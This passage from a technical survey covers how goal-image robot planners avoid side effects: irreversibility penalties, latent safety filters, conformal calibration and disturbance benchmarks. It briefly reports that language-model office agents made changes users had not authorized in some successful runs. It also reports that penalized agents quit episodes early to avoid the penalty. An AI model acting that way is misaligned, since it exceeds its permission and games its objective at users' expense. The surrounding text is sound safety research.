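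All of these estimates are less reliable for events that are rare in the training data. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained their step-count network on recordings that seldom passed through the doorway, the planner reached none of its goals. Training on balanced recordings raised success to 100%, in a test with a single version of the world model. Breaking glass is probably even rarer in robot recordings than doorway crossings were in theirs, and breaking more glass to balance the data would be undesirable.

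Missing data can also leave damage unpenalized. Rahaman and colleagues point out that two states with no route between them may get the same value of $h$, which makes the penalty for moving from one to the other zero. Precedence counts have a similar problem if the designer starts with one imaginary pair in each order. With no recordings of a bottle tipping over, the estimate is 1/2 and the penalty is 0, so the robot would be least careful with things it had never seen break. After two recordings, both of a full bottle becoming empty, $\psi(\text{empty}, \text{full})$ is 1/4 and the penalty is 0.5.

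One correction is to treat every change as irreversible until a recording shows otherwise. Sorstkins and colleagues' table allows this, since the designer can start every value of $\Phi$ at 0. Eysenbach and colleagues tried another form of caution, in which the agent uses the lowest of several networks' estimates of the chance of a reset. In their grid world, an agent with this rule failed to solve the task when the threshold was high, because it wouldn't explore. In the simulated bodies, using the lowest estimate instead of the average or the highest made little difference.

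Finally, the robot may restore only the appearance of a scene. In simulation, a program can compare the state after a reset with the state at the start. A real robot has to judge from its sensors, and Eysenbach and colleagues remark that if it can't distinguish the two, it has succeeded in leaving no trace. By that standard, an upright, empty glass on the tabletop would count as a success. A reset policy trained with the camera alone would learn that spills are easy to reverse, and further practice would only reinforce the error. Kitchen scales under the glass during training would correct this, even if the robot has no scales on the job.

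## Constraints and safety filters for harms named in advance

A penalty on irreversible changes does little to discourage a robot from blocking a fire exit or waving a knife near someone's hand. The owner could write a rule against these harms, such as "keep the exit clear" or "keep the blade at least 30 cm from people". The planner then discards every plan that it predicts will break the rule, however closely the final state matches the goal image.

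On the tabletop, the rule "the glass must stay upright" excludes plan C, as long as the world model predicts the fall. Plans A and B remain, and if the stack of books blocks the detour, the planner uses plan B. The rule doesn't require anyone to choose a weight. If the rule were instead "the glass must not move", a robot with no detour would leave the mug where it is.

### Limits on average and limits at every step

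A designer who knows which harm to prevent can account for it in the planner's objective in several ways. Let $D$ be the distance to the goal image, $c_t$ the harm at step $t$, and $g(x_t)$ a safety margin, such as a blade's distance from the nearest hand minus 30 cm.

| Form | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| Weighted cost | Minimises $D + w\,\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t]$ |
| Limit on expected cost | Minimises $D$ among plans with $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t] \le d$ |
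| Constraint at every step | Minimises $D$ among plans with $g(x_t) \ge 0$ for every $t$ |

When harm is a weighted penalty, enough progress towards the goal can outweigh any amount of it. A limit on expected harm caps only the average, so it still allows rare disasters.

Suppose the mug holds hot tea and somebody is sitting at the table. The designer scores a drip on the table as 1 and a scald as 100, and limits expected harm to 0.05 per job. Plan D carries the mug over the person's arm and scalds them once in 10,000 jobs, so its expected harm is 100/10,000, or 0.01. Plan E takes a longer way round and drips on the table in 6 jobs out of 100, so its expected harm is 0.06. Only plan D meets the limit, but a robot using it for 50 such jobs a day would scald somebody about every 200 days.

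No other limit would accept plan E and reject plan D, because any limit high enough to allow the drips also allows the risk of a scald. The designer could score a scald as 1,000, which would raise plan D's expected harm to 0.1. But the result would still depend on estimating a one-in-10,000 chance correctly, which is hard for a learned world model.

It is safer to prohibit a risky situation than the rare outcome it could lead to. The rule "never hold a hot mug above a person" rejects plan D because the mug passes over the arm, whatever the chance of a scald. The rule "never scald anyone" is harder to apply because almost every plan has some tiny chance of breaking it, so practical systems allow a small probability of violation. If that probability is 2%, plan D is acceptable under this rule.

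Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, limit expected cumulative cost, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process. An earlier planning method adds such a limit to the cross-entropy search, admitting a candidate to the elites only if its predicted total cost is low enough. Latyshev and colleagues set the threshold from the average predicted cost of plans proposed by a separately learned, cautious policy. They acknowledge that a constrained Markov decision process permits some violations during training, which limits how safe the final policy can be. Researchers have also tried a cost limit in ManipulaTHOR, using the algorithm PPO-Lagrangian.

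### When failure can no longer be avoided

A constraint on the present state can still be satisfied when it is too late to prevent the harm. A glass leaning past its balance point hasn't fallen, so it still satisfies "no fallen glasses", but the arm may have no way to catch it.

Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, works out from which states a failure is already unavoidable. It traditionally needs exact equations of motion, which nobody has for a bag of sweets. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced the equations with a learned world model. Their latent safety filter works as follows:

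1. Train a world model on recordings that include failures.
2. Label images as failed or not, and train a classifier $\ell(z)$ that gives an embedding $z$ a positive score if it is safe and a negative score if it shows a failure.
3. Use the world model $f$ to learn a value function $V$, which should satisfy

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(f(z,a))\big\}$$

4. Before the robot acts, predict the result of the proposed action. If the value of the predicted state is above a small margin, let the action proceed. Otherwise, use the action with the highest value.

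$V(z)$ is the worst score the robot will encounter if it does its best from now on. Suppose an upright glass scores 1, a leaning glass 0.4 and a fallen glass −1. If the leaning glass will fall whatever the robot does, its value is $\min(0.4, -1) = -1$, so the filter already treats it as a failure. Because the formula takes the minimum over time rather than the sum, later good steps can't make up for a failure.

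Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car, for which they could compute the exact answer. The filter kept the car away from an obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting positions where safety was possible. A version that received the car's true position did so from 246.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but a fall by either one counted as a violation. The baselines were Dreamer, which learned the task with a penalty for falling blocks, and SQRL, a filter that estimates each action's risk of causing a violation and rejects the action if that risk is above a chosen threshold.

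| Method | Lifted without a violation | Violation | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, weighted penalty | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter had the best results, but the robot still broke the rule in a fifth of its attempts. In one recording, the filter predicted at step 14 that the blocks would fall, whereas the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, after they had fallen.

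The researchers also tested the filter on a real Franka arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. They counted a violation if any sweet fell out. The training data consisted of 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which people spilled sweets deliberately or carelessly, and the researchers labelled the failures by hand. They paired the filter with a policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end after training on a sealed one. The filter reduced spills from 11 of 15 attempts to 4, three of which involved a single sweet. It didn't interfere with a policy that already lifted the bag correctly.

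The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the bags as similar but the world model mispredicted how they would move. They say their implementation has no formal guarantee, because the world model, classifier and value function can all be wrong.

### Choosing a threshold by conformal calibration

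A filter needs a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable scores. Conformal calibration is a way to set it using examples held out from the filter's training. For a score that rises with danger, the designer scores known hazards and sets the threshold so that only a small share $\delta$ of them fall below it. If the next hazard comes from the same source as these examples, the filter will accept it with probability at most $\delta$.

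In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) calibrated filters with 598 hazards and $\delta = 0.02$. Since $0.02 \times 599$ is just under 12, they used the 11th lowest score as the threshold. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but a poor one usually refuses more safe actions.

To limit the chance of accepting a hazard to $\delta$, the method needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ examples of that hazard. That is 49 examples for a 2% chance and 9,999 for a 0.01% chance. A designer could simulate 9,999 scalds but couldn't reasonably record that many real ones.

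The probability also applies to each hazard separately. If a planner proposes 20 hazardous actions and the filter's errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. The planner may propose hazards unlike the ones used for calibration, because it searches for actions that its world model predicts will have good results. Mootz and colleagues calibrated with random actions, and they leave it to future work to extend the guarantee to actions proposed by a planner.

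### Photographing the failure

A latent safety filter learns one kind of failure in advance. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user specify the failure with a picture when the robot starts. The robot should avoid states that resemble this picture, which makes it the opposite of a goal image.

Similarity between the raw embeddings was a poor guide, so the researchers trained a small network, a projector, to give similar outputs for images that people would regard as similar failures. A state counts as a failure if the cosine similarity between its projected embedding and the picture's exceeds a threshold chosen by conformal calibration. During training, the value function receives random images from the recordings as possible failures, so one filter can handle many rules.

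In the simulated car test, the car failed if it came within 0.5 m of the position in the picture. AnySafe kept the car safe from 92.4% of the starting positions, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle and 83.6% for AnySafe without the projector. The researchers could also adjust AnySafe's caution without retraining it. When they reduced the failure distance to 0.3 m, the car's average closest approach fell from 0.57 m to 0.38 m.

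A person steered a real Franka arm that swept small objects on a table with a brush, and a picture showed where the objects must not end up. In replays of 30 recorded sweeps, AnySafe succeeded more often than three filters that were each trained for one forbidden region. In a separate replay, AnySafe also recognised a forbidden region between two of those, which the three filters missed.

The conformal guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the learned value function, whose errors the researchers assume to be small. The method also works only for failure images like those in the world model's training data.

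A failure picture has some of the same problems as a goal image. A photograph of a fallen glass also shows the arm, the tablecloth and the place where the glass lies, and the projector's training determines which of these matters. In the sweeping task, the researchers trained the projector on the positions of objects. With that training, the photograph would probably rule out a glass in that spot but not a glass falling over somewhere else.

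### Constraints inside the planner

A filter checks an action after the planner has chosen it. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) instead includes the constraint in the planner's search. Its planner, SLS², receives a goal image and minimises latent distance to it, so the paper's experiments are among the most direct tests of a constraint on a goal-image planner.

A classifier $c$ gives each predicted state a score, with positive scores for permitted states. At step $k$ of a plan, the predicted state $\zeta_k$ must satisfy

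$$c(\zeta_k) \ge \eta + \tau_k$$

The threshold $\eta$ comes from conformal calibration and allows for the classifier's errors. The margin $\tau_k$ allows for the world model's errors, which conformal calibration also bounds. The planner calculates how far the world model's errors could push the robot off course, given the corrections it can make along the way. A score of 0.5 is enough when $\eta$ is 0.2 and $\tau_k$ is 0.1, but not if $\tau_k$ has grown to 0.4 later in the plan.

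The researchers ran 35 trials for each of three simulated tasks. In the first, a two-jointed arm had to respect a limit on the angle of its second joint. In the second, a gripper carrying a cube had to stay below 9 cm. In the third, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table shows how often each method obeyed the constraint:

| Method | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |
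| Same constraint without the margin for model errors | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% |

SLS² reached the goal without a violation in 100%, 94% and 89% of trials. Removing the margin led to violations in most cube trials. On the rope task, violations were more common with the latent safety filter than with no constraint, because the filter's value function didn't distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. These comparisons come from the paper that introduced SLS², and the baseline filters might have done better with more tuning.

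The guarantee is that, with at least a chosen probability, the real embeddings stay within the predicted range for the whole plan. It assumes that prediction errors during use resemble those in the calibration data and that the planner's error margins are large enough for the path the robot actually takes. The classifier can still miss a violation inside that range. Nath and colleagues labelled the violations using rules from the simulator and tested the planner on real arms without the safety constraint.

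### Checking physical positions

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) argue in *JEPA-Shield* that physical constraints should be checked in physical terms. They leave a latent world model unchanged and add two networks. One converts predicted embeddings into positions and headings, and the other turns the current camera image into a map of unsafe areas. They then use conformal calibration to determine how far the real path may stray from the predicted one.

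After each action in a plan, the shield checks whether the vehicle could still stop safely from anywhere in the calibrated range. At the first failure, it keeps the last plan that passed, which ends with the vehicle stopping. The planner applies this check to every candidate plan and again to the final average, because the average of safe plans can be unsafe.

The tests covered parking from an overhead view, with 96 scenarios in each of three simulated settings. Colliding, leaving the permitted area or, for a tractor with a trailer, jackknifing counted as a violation. Success meant stopping within 0.8 m and 15 degrees of the target without a violation.

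| Method | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car, photorealistic scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, given a goal image | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| LeWorldModel with a penalty for predicted collisions | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| JEPA-Shield without the calibrated margin | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

JEPA-Shield had no violations in 288 trials. The version with a weighted penalty had violations in 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of trials. For the tractor, removing the shield led to violations in 34.4% of trials. The shield also raised the success rate, since a crash counts as a failure to park.

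Zero violations in 288 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The formal guarantee is weaker than that result. It gives a 95% chance that a plan satisfies the constraints at the end of each 0.2-second block if the robot carries out the plan without replanning, but the robot did replan in the experiments. The guarantee also assumes that the obstacles don't move, that the map of unsafe areas is conservative, and that a safe stop is available at the start.

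JEPA-Shield receives the target as a position rather than an image, so its success rates don't measure how well a goal-image planner would do. Its two added networks also had to learn from the simulator's records of true positions and unsafe areas, in more than 12,000 episodes per setting, and a kitchen has no such records. An arm that stops while holding hot tea over somebody may also be unsafe, whereas a parked car is usually safe.

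### How often a filter refuses safe actions

A filter that rejects every action never accepts a hazardous one, so the violation rate alone is not enough to judge a filter. Mootz and colleagues measured refusals using a cross-entropy planner with goal images, which steered a ball through a U-shaped maze containing one movable block. An action was hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or the braking that followed. When a filter refused an action, the ball braked.

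They calibrated three filters with $\delta = 0.02$. One used the planner's own embedding, one an embedding trained jointly for prediction and safety, and one a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The next table also includes a filter that received the true positions. It reports contacts as a share of all 150 episodes and the other figures as shares of the 109 episodes in which the goal was reachable.

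| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before finishing | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's embedding | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained embedding | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| True positions | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

The separate encoder prevented most contacts without reducing the number of goals reached. Its filter rejected 16% of the safe actions among recorded random actions, compared with 30% for the planner's embedding and 32% for the jointly trained one.

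The researchers explain the difference by grouping similar embeddings and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazard, a filter that gives one output per cell has to block all ten to stop the hazard. In the planner's embedding, 96% to 97% of safe actions shared a cell with a hazard, compared with 44% to 46% with the separate encoder.

The planner's embedding had lost almost all information about the block, although the block was visible in the images. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter that used the planner's embedding couldn't distinguish the two scenes in any pair. It still satisfied the conformal guarantee, accepting 1.8% of all hazards, but it accepted 15.3% of those caused by the block. A calibrated filter for a whole kitchen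 could similarly accept few hazards on average and still barely detect glass.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two situations can be equivalent for the task but differ in something the robot needs to know to act safely. An encoder that works well for a planner may therefore be unsuitable for a safety filter. The maze results suggest giving the filter its own encoder, though they come from only one environment and one world model.

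A filter can also become more conservative when its world model proves unreliable. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing each predicted embedding with the one the robot then observes. When the two differ, the filter evaluates each action by the worst outcome in a wider range of possibilities. This should help against persistent errors, though the first error may already have broken something.

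### Guardrail costs

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed in 2022 that AI systems should choose their actions by minimising costs predicted by a world model. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, his design has six modules, one of which sets up the others, including the cost module, for each task. LeCun's (2023) slides for a talk at MIT divide the cost module into an intrinsic cost and a learned critic and describe its output as "discomfort". In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) said the aim was systems that can learn and plan yet are "steerable and safe".

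The safety part of the proposal is that fixed guardrail costs sit beside the task cost. The task changes from job to job, but the guardrails stay the same. For a goal-image planner, this could be written as

$$J = D(\hat z_T, z_g) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i G_i(\hat z_t)$$

where each $G_i$ is a guardrail, such as a cost for bringing a blade near a person. The attraction is that the system consults the guardrails every time it plans, so safety doesn't depend on its having learned good habits from examples.

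When they are written as a sum, though, the guardrails are weighted costs. If the guardrail against spills adds less than 0.002 to plan C's cost, the planner still spills the water. A designer can turn the guardrails into constraints by making their costs so large that no progress on the task outweighs them, but then a false alarm can stop the robot.

The main objection is that someone has to list the harms and build a detector for each. A guardrail in this formula receives an embedding, and nothing in an embedding is labelled "blade" or "person". The Skittles classifier, a small working example of such a guardrail, needed recordings of spilled sweets, and the filter built on it failed with a different brand. A fixed guardrail can also become unreliable if the encoder keeps learning, because the same embedding may come to represent a different scene.

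Engineers already list hazards for cars and factory machines, and improve the lists after accidents. This is reasonable for a robot with one job in a controlled place, but a goal-image planner may get a different task every day, and a new task can bring hazards that aren't on the list.

### Constraints compared with impact penalties

A constraint protects only what somebody has named. The rule about the upright glass doesn't protect a saucer or a phone. A broad impact penalty can protect things nobody thought of, as it partly did with the green patterns in SafeLife. But a constraint can prohibit harms that are easy to reverse, such as blocking a fire exit.

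Constraints also need more labels than the SafeLife penalty, which needed no examples of damage. Nakamura and colleagues labelled failures in recordings by hand, and AnySafe's test on a sweeping task used 4,000 labelled images for calibration alone.

Both an impact penalty and a safety filter can stop the robot from doing its job. The penalty usually does this when its weight is too high, and the filter often does it when its embedding doesn't separate safe actions from hazards. Loosening the filter's threshold then lets through more hazards of every kind, including the worst ones. The better remedy is an encoder that represents the hazard, such as one trained to distinguish a standing glass from a fallen one on the tabletop.

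## Measuring what was disturbed

A success rate doesn't show whether a penalty or a safety filter protected the rest of the table. Plans A and C both put the mug in its new place, so both count as successes. Comparing two planners also requires measuring what happened to everything else. Most experience with such measurements comes from simulated households.

### Success without disturbance

Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, trained agents to control a one-armed mobile robot in ManipulaTHOR, a kitchen simulator. The robot had to find an object such as a potato or a pan, pick it up with a magnet, carry it to another place and release it within 200 steps. It received the coordinates of its target and depth images, which record how far away each surface is. It learned by trial and error which action to take, without a goal image or a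 search over plans. It practised in 19 kitchens, and the main results come from tests in five other kitchens with kinds of object it had never carried.

An episode counted as a success without disturbance if the robot delivered its object and the final distances of all the other objects from their starting positions added up to less than about 1 cm.

An agent from earlier work delivered the object in 61.7% of episodes. It did so without disturbance in only 29.8% of all episodes. Ni and colleagues gave the agent a better image encoder, more ways to move and longer training, among other changes. Success rose to 82.7%, while success without disturbance rose only to 35.5%. In one episode, the robot carried a silver pot from the stove to the dining table as asked, and pushed a coffee maker and a toaster off the counter on the way.

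The researchers then penalized disturbance, using the form of penalty that adds up over an episode to the final displacement. When the penalty applied from the start of training, the success rate fell to 18.0%. Of the 20 agents trained this way, some with additional learning tasks, 16 succeeded in less than 10% of episodes. These 16 picked up the object in 94.1% of episodes, which earned a bonus, and then ended the episode within about seven steps, before they could disturb much.

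Training worked better when the agent learned the task before the penalty was added. After 20 million frames without the penalty and 25 million with it, the agent succeeded in 80.1% of episodes, and succeeded without disturbance in 46.5%.

PPO-Lagrangian, which treats disturbance as a constraint and adjusts the penalty's weight during training, did worse. This may be partly because the constraint required the average disturbance to be zero or less. Displacement can't be negative, so disturbance could never fall below that limit, and the algorithm raised the weight after every violation but could never lower it. The comparison also favours the two-stage agent, which trained for a period without any penalty.

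| Training | Success | Success without disturbance | Share of successes without disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent from earlier work | 61.7% | 29.8% | 48% |
| Improved agent, no penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% | 43% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, initial weight 1 | 30.8% | 15.2% | 49% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, initial weight 15 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Penalty in a second stage | 80.1% | 46.5% | 58% |

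Being able to look around also seems to have helped. The researchers let the robot tilt its camera and rotate its arm, after noticing that agents often couldn't see what they were about to hit. The best agent almost always began by looking down.

In about 5% of episodes, the two-stage agents moved other objects and later put them back. Ni and colleagues designed the metric to allow this because a robot sometimes has to clear its way. They also chose to compare positions and ignore collisions because a simulator can report positions easily, whereas detecting collisions requires contact forces, and because an agent that relies on a camera can learn little about effects it can't see. The last reason makes sense for training, but a test can use measurements that the robot doesn't have.

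### Careful robots and idle ones

The last column of the table may not be a good measure of care. The two-stage agent and the agent that mostly quit both score 58%, but an agent that rarely finishes may finish only the easy episodes, where nothing is in its way.

Counting disturbed objects has a similar weakness. In *HumanCLAW*, Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine vision-language models direct a simulated human body through furnished houses. The body had to find a target and walk up to it, then sit on it if it was a bed, couch or toilet. The researchers counted the movable objects that the body displaced, directly or indirectly, and measured how far they moved.

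Qwen3.5-27B displaced the fewest objects, 0.93 per episode, but it also took the fewest steps and never sat on a target. Gemini 3.1 was the most successful model, sitting on its target in 16.8% of the relevant episodes, and it displaced 1.50 objects per episode. In a smaller test with another model, the researchers removed a component that checks each proposed movement. The number of displaced objects fell from 1.35 to 0.71, but the share of episodes in which the body reached its target also fell, from 27% to 2%.

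*MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, reports safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures separately. It also reports how often the robot engaged with the task, because trials in which the robot does nothing count as safe failures.

Unsafe failures can be common. *ManipScope* (2026) examined 7,757 failed episodes from ten trained robot policies that had to pick one object from several. In 88.3% of these episodes, at least one of the wrong objects moved by more than 5 cm. The rate of success without disturbance does not distinguish these failures from ones in which the robot stood still.

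### What other benchmarks count

Room rearrangement is one of the tasks closest to planning with a goal image. The agent first walks through a room in its goal state. Some objects are then moved, and the agent has to restore the room. *Visual Room Rearrangement* (2021) reports how many objects the agent changed, but warns that neither a high nor a low number is better in itself, because moving nothing and moving many things at random are both poor strategies.

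*SplatR* (2024), a system for this task, uses two further scores from a public rearrangement challenge. The strict score is the share of misplaced objects that the agent put right, but it drops to zero if the agent moved anything that was already in place. This penalizes any disturbance heavily, but moving one book lowers the score as much as moving ten vases. The other score divides the remaining distance from the goal state by the distance at the start, so progress with one object can mask the disturbance of another. If the agent returns a chair that was 2 m out of place but shoves a vase 30 cm, the remaining share is 0.3/2, or 15%, which suggests the task is mostly done despite the displaced vase.

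The position paper *Rearrangement* (2020) scores the share of goal conditions that the final scene satisfies, so damage lowers the score only if a condition concerns the damaged object. *BEHAVIOR* (2021) also defines its 100 household activities by conditions on the starting and final scenes, but adds metrics that apply to every activity, including disarrangement and a metric normalized to human performance. Some tasks in the Habitat simulator limit contact force. This detects a hard knock against a cabinet that doesn't move, but not a gentle push that slides a glass off a table.

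Several benchmarks from 2026 count disturbance more directly. *Inhabitant* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2026) used a language model to direct a simulated body through 75 household tasks and counted the other objects that ended more than 5 cm from where they began. With Claude Opus 5.5, the system completed 98.7% of the tasks and displaced an average of one other object per task.

A robot in a real home would probably do worse, because it couldn't undo a movement after seeing the result, as the system could in the simulator. The system made about 17 tries per task, and the score covers only the movements it kept. When the researchers made it keep every try in a 20-task subset, body contacts with furniture and walls rose from 7.8 to 30.4 per episode.

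Other researchers have made tidying up part of the task. In *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm performs laboratory experiments, such as measuring the concentration of an acid. To succeed, it must also put back every part that the objective doesn't use. When the three strongest agents had passed every earlier step, they passed this last one in only 55% to 79% of runs. The requirement penalizes mess that remains at the end, but if it checks only the positions of objects, a robot could empty a glass and still pass by putting it back in the right place.

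Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, measured both the final displacement and the total path length of distractors, the objects that a task gives no reason to move. They compared seven robot policies in simulation. These are four of them:

| Policy | Success | Final displacement of distractors | Path length of distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 98.0% | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.1% | 0.030 | 0.036 |
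| π0.5 | 96.6% | 0.211 | 0.687 |
| FastWAM | 95.3% | 0.212 | 0.673 |

VLA-JEPA and π0.5 differ by half a percentage point in success, but by a factor of 7 in final displacement and 19 in path length. For π0.5, the path length is more than three times the final displacement, so many objects must have moved back and forth or taken a roundabout route. Both measures are averages over all the distractors in a scene, so they can understate a serious accident. If the robot shoves one of 20 distractors 40 cm and the others stay still, the average is only 2 cm.

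Checks of the final state have the same weakness for software agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal, the agent also made a change the user hadn't authorized. A check of the final state alone would have passed these runs. Excluding ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first, lowers the share to 4.1%.

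### A protocol for testing a planner

These benchmarks suggest a procedure for judging a goal-image planner. It is a proposal, not an established standard:

1. Before the first trial, write down which changes the task asks for and which are acceptable on the way. List the events that nobody could undo, such as a spill or a broken seal.
2. At every step, log each object's position, orientation and condition, along with anything the robot touches. Keep logging for a while after the robot stops.
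3. Run a no-action control, in which the robot holds still in the same starting scene for the same length of time.
4. Have a careful person steer the robot through the same job, to estimate how much disturbance is unavoidable.
5. Run the planner many times and keep every attempt.
6. Report success, endpoint disturbance, peak disturbance and irreversible events as separate numbers, for failed trials as well as successful ones.

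The log in step 2 should come from a source other than the planner's encoder, such as the true positions in a simulator or, in a real laboratory, sensors that the planner doesn't have. The planner chose the plan whose predicted embedding scored best, so a score based on the same embedding would miss whatever the encoder fails to capture.

Logging should also continue after the robot reaches its goal. Hara and Suzuki's success criteria don't cover that period, but an arm that places the mug correctly can still knock over the glass as it withdraws.

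The control shows what would have happened anyway. If $p^i_t$ is the position of object $i$ at step $t$ of the test, and $q^i_t$ is its position at the same step of the control, then

$$\text{endpoint}_i = \lVert p^i_T - q^i_T \rVert, \qquad \text{peak}_i = \max_{1 \le t \le T} \lVert p^i_t - q^i_t \rVert$$

where $T$ is the last step logged. This is the inaction baseline, used here to score a finished trial, as it was in SafeLife. An examiner with a simulator can run the control directly, without relying on a world model's prediction.

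The control shares a weakness of that baseline. If the robot stops a ball that would otherwise have rolled 30 cm down a sloping tray, the robot's score shows 30 cm of disturbance. Whether that matters depends on what the examiner wrote down in step 1.

On a real table with people around it, the examiner can't replay the same minute without the robot. The examiner can instead test in a room where nothing else moves, or have an actor follow the same script with and without the robot. If chance affects the scene, several control runs without the robot will show how much the objects vary on their own.

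The careful operator in step 4 is a realistic standard for judging a planner. When the stack of books blocks the detour on the tabletop, the operator would probably push the glass aside and put it back. A planner that does the same has caused no more disturbance than the job required. Suppose the operator can do the job without disturbance in 70 of 100 scenes. A planner that manages 46 should then be compared with 70, not 100. The 46.5% from ManipulaTHOR would be easier to interpret beside a figure for a careful operator.

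The operator's result is only an estimate of the least disturbance needed, since a more skilled person might find a gentler way. The standard also depends on the robot, so a person controlling the same arm and seeing through the same cameras is a fairer comparison than a person using both hands.

### Scores for the three plans

Here are the scores for the plans on the invented tabletop, with nobody else in the room and the glass as the only other object that moves:

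| Measure | Do nothing | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's terminal cost | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Mug in its new place | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Endpoint displacement of the glass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success without disturbance, 1 cm limit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other objects left more than 5 cm away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Peak displacement of the glass | 0 | 0 | 20 cm | 10 cm |
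| Path length of the glass | 0 | 0 | 40 cm | 20 cm |
| Irreversible events | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Plan C scores as well as plan A on every endpoint measure. A robot that emptied a glass of water during every job would have a perfect record under the ManipulaTHOR criterion. Peak displacement and path length detect that something happened to the glass, but they make plan B look worse than plan C. Only the measure in the last row identifies the spill, and it requires that the simulator model water or that someone weigh the glass afterwards.

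Combining the rows into a single score hides how they were weighted. Suppose a plan gets 0.1 penalty points for each centimetre of peak displacement and 1 point for each irreversible event. Plan B gets 2 points for moving the glass 20 cm. Plan C also gets 2, with 1 for moving the glass 10 cm and 1 for the spill. Under this scoring, a spill counts the same as moving the glass 10 cm, but a reader who saw only the totals wouldn't know that anyone had made that choice.

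Someone who has to choose one planner can still rank the measures. For most homes, it would be sensible to compare irreversible events first and consider peak displacement only when those are about equal. The report should also list each irreversible event, because five torn sugar sachets matter less than one broken heirloom.

### Choosing a threshold

A yes-or-no score needs a limit below which movement doesn't count, and the benchmarks define this limit differently. Suppose a robot moves three objects by 4 cm each. Ni and colleagues would count the episode as disturbed because the movements total 12 cm. *Inhabitant* would not, because it applies a 5 cm limit to each object.

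A limit on total movement becomes stricter as a scene gets more crowded. If measurement errors make 30 objects each appear to move 0.5 mm, the total is 1.5 cm, and the episode fails a 1 cm limit even though the robot touched nothing. The no-action control reveals this problem. If the total exceeds the limit while the robot holds still, the limit is too low or the sensors aren't accurate enough.

A single limit for all objects is also crude. Moving a newspaper 5 cm hardly matters, but the same movement can knock a glass off a table or ruin the alignment of a surveyor's level. The examiner can set a separate limit for each object, as long as they do so before anyone sees the results.

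Ni and colleagues plotted the share of episodes that succeeded with less than a given amount of disturbance, for many different amounts, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single limit. The two-stage agents did better than the agents trained without a penalty at every limit below 2.5 m. With a limit of about 1 m, their success rate was around 80%, close to their overall rate. Most of the successes that failed the 1 cm test therefore involved less than a metre of total movement, though that is still enough to knock a glass off a table.

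### How many trials

Serious accidents should be rare, so it takes many trials to measure how often they happen. If a robot breaks nothing in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true breakage rate is about $3/n$ when $n$ is large. After 300 clean trials the limit is about 1%. After ten, the exact figure is 26%, so the robot could still be breaking something in about one job in four. The V-JEPA 2 evaluation used ten trials per task in each laboratory, which was enough to show large differences in success but would be too few to estimate a breakage rate precisely.

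Comparing two planners takes more. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level:

| True rates of the two planners | Trials needed for each |
|---|---|
| 35% and 45% success without disturbance | About 370 |
| 1% and 2% spills | About 2,300 |

Starting both planners from the same scenes can reduce the number of trials needed, because differences between the scenes then affect both planners equally. Simulators make thousands of trials practical, but a real arm that takes two minutes per trial would have to run continuously for more than three days to complete 2,300.

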